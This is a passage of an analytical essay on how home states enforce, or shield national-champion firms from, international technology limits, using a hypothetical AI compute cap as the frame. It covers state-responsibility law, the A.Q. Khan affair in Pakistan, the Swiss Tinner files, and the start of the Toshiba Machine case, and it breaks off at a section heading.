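# Home governments shielding national AI champions from international accountability

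## How international limits reach private firms, and when protecting a firm becomes shielding it

International agreements on dangerous technology bind governments. When a private company breaks a limit in such an agreement, its home state, where it is based and whose law mainly governs it, normally investigates and punishes it. This works well enough while the home state wants the limit to hold. Enforcement becomes doubtful when the firm is a national champion, one that its government treats as important to national prestige, security or economic strength, because the government then has to police a company it would rather protect. The best-known cases, all from the trade in weapons technology, are Pakistan's treatment of the nuclear engineer A.Q. Khan, Japan's first response to illegal exports by the company Toshiba Machine, and China's defence of firms that other governments accused of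 weapons-related exports.

Artificial intelligence may raise the same problem. A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable AI models, and their governments have obvious reasons to value them. Suppose that states accepted a common cap on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. The cap would be an agreed limit, meaning a restriction that states have accepted in a treaty or common arrangement, as opposed to one state's own sanctions. Each developer's home state would have to enforce the cap against it. How far a home state could avoid doing so depends partly on what international law requires of it and partly on what it would gain and lose.

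### From a treaty to a factory

A treaty is a promise between states, so a company cannot, strictly speaking, break it. A company can break the national law that its home state passes to keep that promise. *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, a post on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog, notes that international law is still addressed mainly to states, even on business and human rights. In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that corporations have climate obligations of their own, but the concrete duties it spelled out fell on states, which must pass laws that make companies act.

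An international limit reaches a firm through several steps, and the home state carries out nearly all of them. The government accepts the limit, and the legislature turns it into national law with penalties. Agencies license the activity, collect reports from firms and inspect them. Prosecutors and courts deal with breaches.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, allows inspections of private chemical plants as well as government sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, gives this as one reason why national law matters so much. Article VII obliges each state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do (text from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).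 The state must enact criminal law to enforce this prohibition. It must also not permit such activity in any place under its control, which requires active prevention as well as a statute. A further clause extends the criminal law to conduct abroad, but OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* (2019), a guide for governments, describes that minimum as covering natural persons. The law must therefore cover a manager who makes a chemical weapon abroad, but it need not cover the company that employs the manager.

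The state also acts as an intermediary between chemical plants and OPCW inspectors. It must designate a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and other member states, but the treaty lets each government decide what form this office takes. In a country with little chemical industry, it can consist of one or two people inside a ministry. Plants and traders report to the state, which sends yearly declarations to the OPCW. The state must also admit OPCW inspectors and ensure that plants are ready for them. The OPCW guide lists these as obligations. It lists checking plants' declarations against other sources, and requiring plants to keep the records behind them, as best practice, though both steps would matter a good deal in a contested case. A government that accepts a plant's figures without checking them therefore departs from best practice but, going by this list, does not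 clearly breach an obligation.

The OPCW's summary of the treaty describes Article XII as providing for sanctions against a state party that does not uphold its obligations, but contains no matching procedure against a company. The OPCW also tracks whether governments have passed the laws the treaty requires, and its Director-General reported their status as of 31 July 2025 in the *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Such a report can show that a law exists much more easily than it can show whether a prosecutor would use it against a favoured firm.

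The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) follows the same route without relying on a weapons treaty. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all states. Every state must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and guard related materials, police their borders, control exports, and set criminal or civil penalties for breaches of their export laws. The Council called on states to inform industry of its obligations under these laws.

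The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. On its face, a firm that exports sensitive equipment under a valid licence is therefore not a non-state actor, and any question about the export is one for the government that granted the licence. Enforcement is weaker than it is for chemical weapons. The UN Security Council set up a committee to examine implementation and called on governments to send it a first report within six months, but it named no penalty for a state that passes the right law and then doesn't use it. The resolution also creates no inspectorate, whereas the OPCW can send its own inspectors into a chemical plant.

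### When a firm's act counts as the state's own

The rules of state responsibility determine whether a firm's breach is also a breach by its government. These rules of international law define when an act counts as a state's own and what the state then owes. The usual statement of them is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law. The articles are not a treaty, and in 2002 a chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia advised caution because they do not bind states. Courts still rely on them heavily, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, described the rule in Article 8 as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

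Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. By default, the articles do not attribute private conduct to the state. A United Nations volume that prints the Commission's commentary alongside later court decisions explains that international law could in theory attribute to a state the conduct of every person and company that belongs to it, but avoids this to limit responsibility to the state as an organisation and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Four of the articles matter most for companies, and the compute cap shows how each would work.

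Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, such as a ministry, regulator, court or provincial government, counts as the state's own, whatever the organ's rank. A government laboratory that broke the cap would put its state in breach at once, but a private developer would not, because it is not an organ.

Under Article 5, the conduct of a body outside the government counts as the state's if the law empowers it to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity at the time. Ownership is not decisive. The commentary in the United Nations volume gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing is an act of the state but whose ticket sales are not. By analogy, if the law gave a developer the power to certify other firms' models, a false certificate could be the state's act, but an oversized training run of the developer's own would remain private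 conduct.

Article 8 covers private parties who in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct at issue. In a 1986 case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the ICJ held that heavy subsidies and general control over the contra rebels did not make all their acts attributable to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations occurred. In its 1999 Tadić judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal preferred a looser test of overall control over organised armed groups, but the Commission observed that the tribunal was answering a different legal question, and the ICJ applied its stricter test again in 2007. Under the commentary, the starting presumption is that state-owned companies are separate from the state.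 When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property, a claims tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct it. So a training run would be the state's act if a defence ministry ordered it. Subsidies and large public contracts would not make it so, and neither would a controlling shareholding without evidence that the government had used it to direct the run.

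Under Article 11, conduct that was private when it happened becomes the state's to the extent that the state later "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. In the classic case, the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, the ICJ held that the Iranian authorities turned the militants' occupation into an act of state when they approved it and decided to prolong it. Verbal approval is normally insufficient, according to the commentary in the United Nations volume, because governments often endorse conduct without taking responsibility for it. A minister who calls the accusation against a developer a smear, or praises the model that came out of the forbidden training run, has probably not adopted the firm's breach, which would remain private in law.

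### Due diligence and the gap it leaves

When none of these articles applies, the state may still be responsible for its own omission if it failed in due diligence, its duty to take reasonable steps to prevent and punish harmful acts by private actors under its control. In 1923 assassins killed the chairman and several members of an international boundary commission on Greek soil. The jurists whom the League of Nations consulted answered that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal. The duty applies both before and after the harm, and governments protect firms mostly in the second stage.

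The ICJ strengthened this idea in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), a briefing by an environmental policy institute, notes that a state may be responsible for not taking the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. *A starting point, but not the final word*, by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, explains that the test is whether the state took the measures open to it, and that failing to reach the desired result is not in itself a breach. The opinion concerned the climate, and the content of the duty depends on the rule it serves, so the opinion does not necessarily settle what states owe under an arms or AI agreement.

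If a treaty requires a state to enact a law and the state does not, the breach is easy to establish, because anyone can read the statute book and the breach does not depend on proof of damage. A failure to enforce the law is much harder to establish. For example, a foreign government might have satellite images and a former employee's testimony suggesting that a developer broke the compute cap. The home state says it will investigate, and some months later it announces that it found nothing.

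If the investigation was a sham, it is attributable to the home state, because investigators and prosecutors are state organs under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles. The state could not defend itself by relying on its own courts, since under Article 3 international law determines whether an act is wrongful, even if national law treats the act as lawful. The difficulty is proving that the investigation was a sham. The training logs, engineers and data centres are all in the home state, and the Commission deliberately left questions of proof out of its articles. It also created no prosecutor or court. A state that did not order the breach may therefore owe little more than an investigation, which it conducts itself.

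The consequences are also mild by the standards of criminal law. A state in breach must stop, offer guarantees against repetition where circumstances require them, and make reparation for the injury it caused. An injured state may take countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations towards the offender, but only to induce compliance and in proportion to the injury. The articles give way to special rules, so governments could agree to a stricter treaty that makes each state answer for its developers whether or not the state had been careless.

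### Five methods of shielding

Shielding here means that a home state uses its powers to keep a firm from being investigated or punished for a breach, despite good evidence that the firm committed it. It takes five main forms, described below in roughly the order investigators would encounter them.

1. Not looking. The regulator opens no case, or opens one and does not ask for the records that would settle it. This is the cheapest method and the hardest to prove, since an outsider sees only that nothing has happened.
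2. Withholding information. The government knows something and keeps it from treaty partners or inspectors, or passes on a declaration that it has reason to disbelieve.
3. Refusing access. Inspectors cannot enter a site, read documents or speak to a witness. Pakistan's refusal to let foreign investigators interview Khan belongs here. Everyone can see the refusal, though not what lies behind it.
4. Punishing lightly or pardoning. The state accepts that a breach took place and then empties the finding of its consequences. Japan's first penalties for Toshiba Machine were light, and Pakistan pardoned Khan. A fair measure of lightness is how the same state treats similar offences by firms it cares less about.
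5. Retaliating against the accuser. The government imposes costs on the state, company or witness that brought the evidence, for instance through trade restrictions or by punishing firms that cooperate with a foreign inquiry.

A government can use several of these at once, and one often leads to another. For example, a regulator that did not investigate has no file to hand over, and a state that refused access can later say that nobody proved the case.

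### What falls outside the definition

A government can appear to other countries to be shielding a firm when it is not, probably most often because it lacks the means to enforce the rules. Resolution 1540 recognises that some states lack the legal infrastructure, experience or resources to carry it out, and invites others to help them. The OPCW likewise trains officials from countries with little experience of the subject. Offering help is also a useful way to distinguish inability from shielding, since a government that cannot investigate loses little by accepting foreign experts, while one that is protecting a firm has reason to refuse them. The test is imperfect because governments also refuse foreign experts out of pride or fear of espionage.

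Whether a government is ignorant of problems at a firm or is refusing to look depends on what evidence has reached it. A regulator that has never received a sign of trouble is not shielding anyone, although it may have set up its supervision carelessly, which may itself breach due diligence. If it still does nothing after another state or a whistleblower gives it credible evidence, it is choosing not to act.

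A government may also be right to defend its firm. Accusations can be mistaken, and rivals have commercial reasons to make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for consultation and clarification over compliance concerns, and a state that uses such a procedure to rebut a charge, with records that others can check, is using the treaty as intended. A firm can have real trade secrets and a state real military ones, so secrecy alone does not show that a government is shielding its firm. Refusing every way of checking the claim, including those that would protect the secrets, does count against the government.

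The definition also excludes defending a firm against another state's unilateral law. If one country forbids exports to a third and then punishes a foreign company that never agreed to the ban, the company's home state breaks no promise by objecting. Several governments have blocking rules, national laws that forbid firms to comply with another state's sanctions. A government that uses them in such a case is disputing jurisdiction. But the same rules can shield a firm when the foreign measure enforces a limit that the home state has itself accepted. Real cases are often mixed, because a country's own control list may overlap with one that many states have agreed on, and the two governments will then describe the same export differently.

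All of this depends heavily on whether there is "good evidence", and the home state and its accuser will seldom agree on that. An outside observer can at least ask whether the government would have acted the same way if the evidence had concerned a firm of no importance to it.

### A rule of thumb for when a government will shield

The law describes what a home state owes. Whether it will pay what it owes is a matter of incentives, and a rough rule helps to keep them apart. A government shields a firm when

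L > p × S + H

L is the government's loss if the firm is held to account: it loses the capability the firm provides, jobs and prestige, and its own part in the breach is exposed. p is the probability that others discover the shielding, and S is the penalty the state then bears, whether sanctions, lost trade or lost trust. H is the harm from leaving the firm unchecked. A government that shields the firm bears H in any case and S only if others catch it, so the right-hand side is the expected loss from shielding and the left-hand side is the loss from holding the firm to account.

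This rule is a simplification made for this text. It treats a government as one actor with a settled view of its interests, though a trade ministry and a security service may want opposite things. The quantities have no common unit, and H includes harm to foreigners only to the extent that the government cares about it. The rule also assumes that a government keeps the benefit of protecting the firm even after it is caught. If exposure forces the government to punish the firm, it loses L on top of S, and the condition becomes (1 − p) × L > p × S + H. This is harder to meet, so the simple form somewhat overstates the temptation to shield the firm.

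Even so, the rule connects the incentives with the law. The home state's control of the evidence keeps p low, and the limits on reparation and countermeasures keep S low. Attribution affects L in a way that gives a government the most reason to shield a firm when the government itself is most to blame. If a ministry directed the breach, a proper trial of the firm could produce the proof that Article 8 requires to attribute the breach to the state.

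The five methods also affect different terms. Not looking and withholding information are attempts to keep p small. A pardon is public, so it does not reduce p and makes sense only for a government that expects S to be bearable. Retaliation is also public, and is meant to reduce S by discouraging others from imposing it. Refusing access falls in between, since it reveals that the government is hiding something but not what.

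Rearranging the rule shows that the penalty S must be at least (L − H) / p to remove the temptation. If the chance of discovery halves, the penalty must double to have the same effect. Where H is larger than L, a government would want to check its own firm even if nobody abroad were watching.

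## A pardon and refused interviews in Pakistan after the A.Q. Khan network

Pakistan's protection of A.Q. Khan is probably the best-documented case of a government keeping foreign investigators away from a man it valued. Khan ran a state laboratory rather than a private company: Khan Research Laboratories, which enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. But he sold nuclear technology abroad through private traders and companies, and many Pakistanis credited him with giving them the bomb, so the government faced much the same choice as it would over a national champion. It used three of the five methods of shielding: it withheld information, refused access and pardoned him.

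The case does not fully fit the definition of shielding, because it is unclear which agreed limit Khan himself broke. Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box* points out that the treaty's ban on sharing weapons technology therefore did not bind it. Resolution 1540, which requires states to outlaw such trafficking, came in April 2004, after the pardon. But Khan helped other states break limits that his own government had not accepted. Libya, for example, had promised to report its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activities, but it hid a long series of imports.

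### What the network sold

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. At around 5 percent the uranium can fuel a power station, and the same machines can enrich it further for a bomb. In the early 1970s Khan, then a young metallurgist, translated centrifuge documents for Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. He took the designs back to Pakistan and built up a network of European suppliers for the country's own programme. According to *Shopping for Bombs* (Corera, 2006), he and his suppliers began selling to other governments as well in the mid-1980s.

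Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs in a Dubai hotel room in 1987. They came back around 1993 for machines and parts, and the last known contact was in 1999. North Korea seems to have received centrifuge technology in the 1990s in exchange for missile technology. This is the most disputed of the three deals because both governments denied it, and Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time of the scandal, said Pakistan had paid cash for the missiles.

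Libya bought more from the network than any other customer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report to its governing board, records that Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997, and later ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type. Libya also received about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. In late 2001 or early 2002 the network supplied documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. Libya never received the rotating parts for the advanced centrifuges, and the IAEA found no sign that it had begun work on a weapon.

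### From denial to pardon

The Pakistani government had received warnings well before 2003. In 2000 its military intelligence service, the ISI, raided an aircraft that Khan had chartered for North Korea, but found nothing. In 2001 Musharraf, a general who had taken power in a coup two years earlier, removed Khan from the laboratory. He later admitted doing so to stop Khan from passing on more secrets.

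In the autumn of 2003, CIA director George Tenet met Musharraf in a New York hotel and confronted him with details of Khan's activities. In October Iran told the IAEA that it had used foreign suppliers, and in November Pakistan opened an investigation. Libya renounced its weapons programme on 19 December, which exposed the network's largest deal. Even so, on 6 January 2004, when journalists asked Pakistan's information minister about transfers to Libya, he called the idea "total madness".

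On 4 February Khan apologised in English on state television and took full responsibility, insisting that the government had never authorised what he did. He had agreed to speak in return for assurances that he would not be prosecuted, according to a cabinet minister and a person who helped broker the deal. *Pakistani President Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (PBS NewsHour, 2004) repeats their account from The Washington Post.

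Musharraf announced the pardon the next day, 5 February. He said that Khan had acted out of greed, and that investigators had questioned two former army chiefs, Mirza Aslam Beg and Jehangir Karamat, without finding evidence against them. He did not mention confiscating the money Khan had made. He said Pakistan would accept no United Nations supervision of its weapons programme and would give the IAEA no documents, though IAEA officials could come to discuss the results of Pakistan's own inquiry. The Christian Science Monitor, in *Pakistan and its proliferator*, quotes his reason: "This is a sovereign country." He promised Pakistanis that they would never have to give up their nuclear weapons and missiles.

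Musharraf gave fuller reasons in a December 2004 CNN interview, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Musharraf Scorns Nuclear Probe*. He said that a request to question Khan showed a lack of trust and that Pakistan could question him best. He added that Khan was a hero in Pakistan, where people feared that foreigners wanted to interfere with the nuclear programme. After leaving office, he told The Washington Times (2010) that the request was insulting because it implied that Pakistan was either incapable or bluffing.

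Pakistan's security concern deserves some weight, though being insulted is hardly a reason to refuse an interview. Khan knew a great deal about Pakistan's own weapons, and no nuclear-armed government would let foreigners question such a man without restrictions. But that is a better reason to limit the questions, for instance by having a Pakistani official present who could stop an answer, than to rule out an interview altogether.

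### A closed case

The government confined Khan to his house in Islamabad, where for four years it denied him visitors, a telephone and the internet. It also detained about a dozen other people over the network. In May 2006 it released the last of them, Mohammad Farooq, who had allegedly coordinated the foreign suppliers. At a House International Relations Committee (2006) hearing that month, a member noted that Pakistan had not prosecuted any of Khan's associates. Pakistan's Foreign Office declared the investigation "closed" and said Khan would remain off limits to foreign investigators.

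The restrictions on Khan eased in 2008, as Musharraf lost power, and his house arrest ended on 6 February 2009. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson repeated that day that the case was closed. In late December 2009 the Washington Post published a story based on papers Khan had written around the time of the investigation. In them he named Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, among the officials who had approved a transfer. A month later Khan was back under house arrest, and in March 2010 government lawyers asked a court in Lahore to stop him speaking to foreign media.

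The timing suggests that the confinement did more to silence Khan than to punish him. Nobody had discovered a new sale in the winter of 2009. The new development, as the analyst Joshua Pollack observed in Arms Control Wonk's *The Media, Generals, & Passion of AQ Khan* (2010), was that Khan had named a living official. Khan died in October 2021, apparently without ever giving an in-person interview to the IAEA or American investigators, and the state gave him an official funeral.

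### What the IAEA could not settle without him

The IAEA spent more than four years reconstructing Libya's purchases, and three sets of questions remained open in its 2008 report.

Inspectors could not establish where Libya's uranium hexafluoride came from. They traced the route of the cylinders, but when they compared the impurities in the gas with historical records of similar material, they found no match. According to the Arms Control Association, a Malaysian police report cited American and British intelligence officials who said that a shipment had gone from Pakistan to Libya in 2001, while the IAEA also had uncorroborated information that pointed to North Korea. The origin matters because a shipment from a Pakistani state facility would be hard to explain as one scientist's private business.

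A second set of questions concerned weapon designs. Pakistan's information and the IAEA's interviews revealed the likely origin of most of the sensitive material in the Libyan documents. But the inspectors also learned that members of the network held substantial further information on making a weapon, some of it more up to date than a related document they had found in Iran. Much of this information was electronic and easy to copy, and the IAEA could not establish who had received copies.

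Experts disagreed even about the plans that Libya did receive. Two Western specialists told the Los Angeles Times, for *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005), that the plans were an excellent starting point for a warhead. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the IAEA, wrote that important parts were missing. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, reports that Khan once told an associate he had given Libya plans for a device that would not work. If that was true, Khan was best placed to explain what he had left out.

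Khan had also offered designs to Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials apparently suspected a Western trap and declined. His contacts with Syria are less clear. After the IAEA report appeared, Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade* noted concern that the network might have had unidentified buyers.

An interview with Khan could have helped inspectors correct the record, as evidence from other members of the network did. Libya had told the IAEA that its programme with the network began in 1995. In early 2007 people from the network gave inspectors a different account, and Libya then acknowledged that one of its officials had met Khan in January 1984 and that it had reached an agreement with him by 1991. Khan might have lied, and he often changed his story, but inspectors could have checked his answers against Libyan payment records and his associates' statements, as they did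 with everyone else's answers.

### What Pakistan did hand over

Pakistan's claim that it cooperated is partly true. On 21 May 2005 it gave the IAEA centrifuge components. Inspectors had found traces of enriched uranium on equipment in Libya, which could have meant that Libya was enriching uranium in secret. Libya blamed its foreign supplier, an explanation the IAEA could hardly have checked from Libya alone. The agency analysed the Pakistani components, along with further information from Pakistan and other samples, and concluded that Libya's explanation was consistent with its findings.

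Pakistan also answered written questions from the IAEA, and sources told the Congressional Research Service that it had helped with the investigation of Iran's programme. Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA's work on the network, said in 2011 that Khan had answered some of his questions in writing "through secret channels". In 2009 Ellen Tauscher, a US State Department official, told senators that the United States had obtained a great deal of information about the network without direct access to Khan.

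The government also tightened its own controls. In September 2004 Pakistan adopted a nuclear export law that obliges exporters to notify the government if they suspect a buyer intends to make weapons. A 2010 law set penalties of up to 25 years in prison for leaking nuclear secrets. The State Department reported in 2013 that there was no indication that the Pakistani government had supplied nuclear weapons-related material to anyone since the network was exposed in 2004.

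Pakistan appears to have shut the network down, which was what other governments most urgently wanted, but it has not publicly accounted for who in Pakistan knew about the sales. Written answers are poorly suited to that question, because the officials who pass them on can edit them and an inspector cannot immediately follow up an evasive reply.

### A rogue, an accomplice or a scapegoat

There are three common explanations of the affair. Musharraf said that a greedy scientist acted alone. Many analysts have suspected that the state, or at least the army, knew and approved. Khan's family and friends say that he agreed to take the blame for others. The third explanation is compatible with either of the first two, since a government may reward a guilty man for his silence as well as an innocent one.

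The evidence that Khan acted on his own is stronger than it may look. Corera, a BBC journalist who interviewed people around Khan, concluded that Khan mostly acted alone. European businessmen seem to have driven the 1987 sale to Iran, and Khan received less than a quarter of the money. The Libyan deal looked like a private venture. Benazir Bhutto said she adopted a policy against exporting nuclear technology in December 1988, the month she became prime minister.

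But Musharraf's account is inconsistent. He claimed he first learned of the sales when American officials told him in 2003, yet he had removed Khan in 2001 to prevent further leaks. The army guarded the laboratory, and Pakistan's export regulations exempted agencies of its Ministry of Defence. Musharraf also told The Washington Times that the "massive network" that bought parts for Pakistan's bomb belonged to the government and its intelligence service, not to Khan. He was referring only to the purchasing, not to the sales abroad. Still, if the intelligence service ran the purchasing, it is unclear why it failed to notice that some of the same suppliers were also selling abroad.

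Some evidence that officials knew of the nuclear dealings does not depend on Khan. Robert Oakley, a former US ambassador, recalled General Beg telling him in 1991 about a deal with the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, under which Iran would supply oil and conventional weapons and Beg would help with its nuclear programme. A former assistant to the prime minister at the time also said that Beg had proposed selling nuclear technology to Iran. Beg denied it. Corera thought that Pakistani officials had "a pretty good idea" of the exchange with North Korea. There is much less evidence for Libya.

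Khan's own statements need more caution, because he gave several that cannot all be true:

- In a letter to his wife, written in 2003 when he expected to be arrested, he wrote that the army knew of his dealings with Iran, Libya and North Korea. The journalist Simon Henderson published extracts in 2009. 
- In the televised confession of February 2004 he said that nobody had authorised him.
- In May 2008 he told reporters that the confession had been "handed into my hand", and he dismissed the reports of smuggling as "Western rubbish", according to Time magazine.
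- Around July 2008 he accused Musharraf, the army and the ISI of involvement, and in late 2009 he confirmed a Washington Post story based on his papers. In 2010 he denied the Post's next account.

The 2003 letter is the most valuable of these because Khan wrote it before the pardon, so he was not inventing a grievance about a broken bargain, and because he admits in it to transfers that he later denied. But he sent his papers abroad as insurance, which gave him a strong reason to implicate powerful people. His claim that Bhutto had "probably" given her blessing on Iran sounds like a guess. General Imtiaz, whom he also named, had died by the time of publication. The letter is good evidence that Khan helped Iran and North Korea and moderate evidence that some officers took part, but it does not establish that the government had a policy of selling.

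Khan's 2008 retraction is less credible because he was campaigning for his release at the time, and his denial of all smuggling contradicts his letter and the IAEA's findings in Libya. His complaint that others wrote the confession is more believable because it matches the 2004 reports of a deal.

His widow, Hendrina Khan, gave her account in a 2025 interview with her granddaughter, which Geo News reported in *Widow reveals AQ Khan was betrayed after his confession* (2025). She said that he accepted the role of scapegoat after Musharraf verbally promised him a complete pardon and limited house arrest, and that the terms changed within days. She was close to events, but she had a stake in his reputation and was speaking 21 years later. Time reported in 2008 that Khan claimed he had been promised complete freedom, so the two accounts differ on what Musharraf offered. Both accounts, like the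 cabinet minister's in 2004, say that there was an offer. Her account of the bargain is therefore credible, but it adds little about who had approved the sales.

Judging by the evidence, Khan probably had partners or protectors in the army for some deals and went beyond anything they had agreed to in others. Pollack suggested something similar, a "coalition of the corrupt" in which individual officers helped Khan for their own reasons without a decision by the state. A proper investigation might have shown whether this is right, which is one reason to think the government did not want one.

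The claim that Khan acted on his own would not necessarily have cleared Pakistan legally. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, an official's conduct counts as the state's even when he exceeds his authority, if he acts in his official capacity. Pakistan was not a party to the NPT, so American sanctions law was the more immediate danger to it.

### Why the United States did not insist

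The United States had more leverage over Pakistan than the IAEA did but chose to use little of it in the Khan affair. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. In February 2004 it was preparing an offensive along the Afghan border, and a Pakistani official in Washington confirmed to The Christian Science Monitor that neither country wanted the affair to interfere. If investigators had connected Musharraf's government to the sales, US law might have required sanctions against Pakistan just as the offensive began. Washington therefore had its own reason to accept the claim that Khan had acted alone.

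When journalists asked about the pardon, the State Department's spokesman said it was not a matter for the United States to judge. In March 2004 the United States announced that it would designate Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, which makes military cooperation easier, and the Bush administration proposed $3 billion in aid over five years. President Bush met Musharraf that December and asked for all the information about the network, but not for direct access to Khan. The Congressional Research Service judged that by 2005 the administration appeared "largely to have acquiesced" in Pakistan's refusal.

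The administration could argue that it was getting what it needed, since the sales had stopped and information was arriving, and that a public demand might have weakened Musharraf, whom it regarded as a valuable ally. But Pakistan's leaders learned that refusing would have few consequences for them. In 2009 the State Department sanctioned 13 individuals and three companies over the network, but not Pakistan itself. In the previous section's rule, the penalty S for the state stayed close to zero, even though the transfers were by then public knowledge.

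### The access condition in the 2009 aid law

Congress tried to raise that penalty with the Enhanced Partnership with Pakistan Act, which became law on 15 October 2009. Before Pakistan could receive certain military aid in fiscal years 2011 to 2014, the Secretary of State had to certify each year that it was cooperating in efforts to dismantle nuclear supply networks. One example of cooperation in the law is providing "relevant information from or direct access to" Pakistanis associated with the networks.

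The word "or" made this condition much weaker, because Pakistan could meet it just by supplying information, as it was already doing, while keeping Khan away from foreigners. The U.S. Congress (2009) also let the Secretary waive the condition with seven days' notice if the Secretary found that the waiver was important to national security.

The sums at stake were also modest. According to *Pakistan Assistance* (2011), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the condition covered about $296 million of military financing in fiscal year 2011, almost 10 percent of the $3 billion that the State Department had requested for Pakistan. For 2012 it covered $350 million, or about 12 percent. It did not cover economic aid or the repayments that Pakistan received for its military operations near the Afghan border. An early version of the legislation would also have covered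 a counterinsurgency fund worth more than $1 billion a year, but Congress dropped that part.

Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, signed the first certification on 18 March 2011, in wording close to the law's. The State Department classified the memorandum explaining her reasons, and GAO planned to classify its assessment of them, so the public could not learn what cooperation she had in mind. For 2012 the administration used the waiver instead and notified Congress on 13 September of that year. It issued another waiver in February 2013 to allow transfers of major defence equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan*.

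The condition may have encouraged Pakistan to keep supplying information, though the secrecy makes this impossible to check. It led to no known interview with Khan. To get one, Congress would have had to explicitly require direct access, tie that requirement to money Pakistan could not easily do without, and make the waiver harder to use. The Arms Control Association's analysis had recommended in 2004 that aid depend on full access to Khan. The United States would then have had to be willing to withhold the aid during a war in which it relied on Pakistan, and it probably was not.

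### How other states treated members of the network

Other countries had less to lose by pursuing their part of the network. Malaysia held Khan's assistant, Sayed Abu Tahir Bin Bukhary, whom the IAEA also wanted to interview in 2004, and its police published an account of the trade. South Africa prosecuted two men, Geiges and Wisser, and an engineering company. Their plea agreement of September 2007 included a statement Tahir had made the year before, describing what Khan had told him about the Libyan bomb plans. The case made public some of the information that the pardon in Pakistan had kept inaccessible.

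Switzerland's conduct was more ambiguous. Its prosecutors were investigating three engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, over centrifuge parts for the network. In May 2008 President Pascal Couchepin announced that the government had destroyed files from the case, including plans for nuclear weapons, under IAEA supervision. He said this was to keep the plans from terrorists. Urs Tinner later said he had worked with the CIA, and critics suspected the government also wanted to hide this. A parliamentary oversight committee criticised the destruction. Copies of some of the files later turned up, and in 2012 a Swiss court convicted all three men, but none of them had to return to prison.

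The IAEA was very worried about electronic weapon designs, so the stated reason for destroying the files was a serious one. It could justify destroying the bomb plans, but it does much less to explain the loss of other evidence. The Swiss government let international inspectors see the sensitive material but made its own prosecutors' work harder, whereas Pakistan kept its main witness from the inspectors and never brought a case. The Tinners were not national champions, and if Switzerland was protecting anything, it was more likely its relationship with the United States than the engineers.

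## Light penalties and late reform in Japan after the Toshiba Machine exports

The United States accepted Pakistan's refusals because it needed Pakistan's help. In 1987 it had much more leverage over Japan, another ally that was slow to act against one of its own companies. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba Corporation, had sold the Soviet Union machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. Japanese officials denied this for about a year. Then, within about five months, police raided the company, prosecutors charged it and parliament rewrote the export law, but the criminal punishment was very light.

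### A committee that could not enforce its own list

The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western allies and Japan agreed which goods not to sell to communist states. CoCom was not established by treaty, and its decisions were not legally binding on its members. A case note in a Waseda University law bulletin, *The export and provision of machine parts and technology*, gives two reasons for the lack of a treaty. Western European governments, above all those of France and Italy, where the left was strong, feared that a public treaty would start a political fight at home. Publishing the list of banned goods would also have shown the communist states what the West was trying to keep from them.

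CoCom's members had to agree unanimously on the list of controlled exports, and each applied it through its own licensing office, customs service and police. According to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), CoCom had a secretariat of about a dozen people and no sanctions for members that ignored the list. Wrubel adds that the United States had usually overlooked its allies' evasions for fear of breaking up the committee. Although all the members had accepted the list, the others had no legal claim against Japan if it failed to punish a company that violated the controls.

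Japan also had a weak legal basis for restricting exports on security grounds. In 1969 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which licensed exports, refused to license 19 of nearly 3,000 items for a Japanese industrial exhibition in China because they were on the CoCom list. The organisers sued, and a Tokyo court ruled that exporting was a fundamental right that MITI could restrict only for economic reasons. MITI continued its controls anyway, and exporters rarely challenged it, according to a later study of Japan's export controls by the Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm. An amendment in 1980 added security clauses, but parliament did not clearly extend them to the export of goods until 1987.

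### Nine axes in the factory, two on the form

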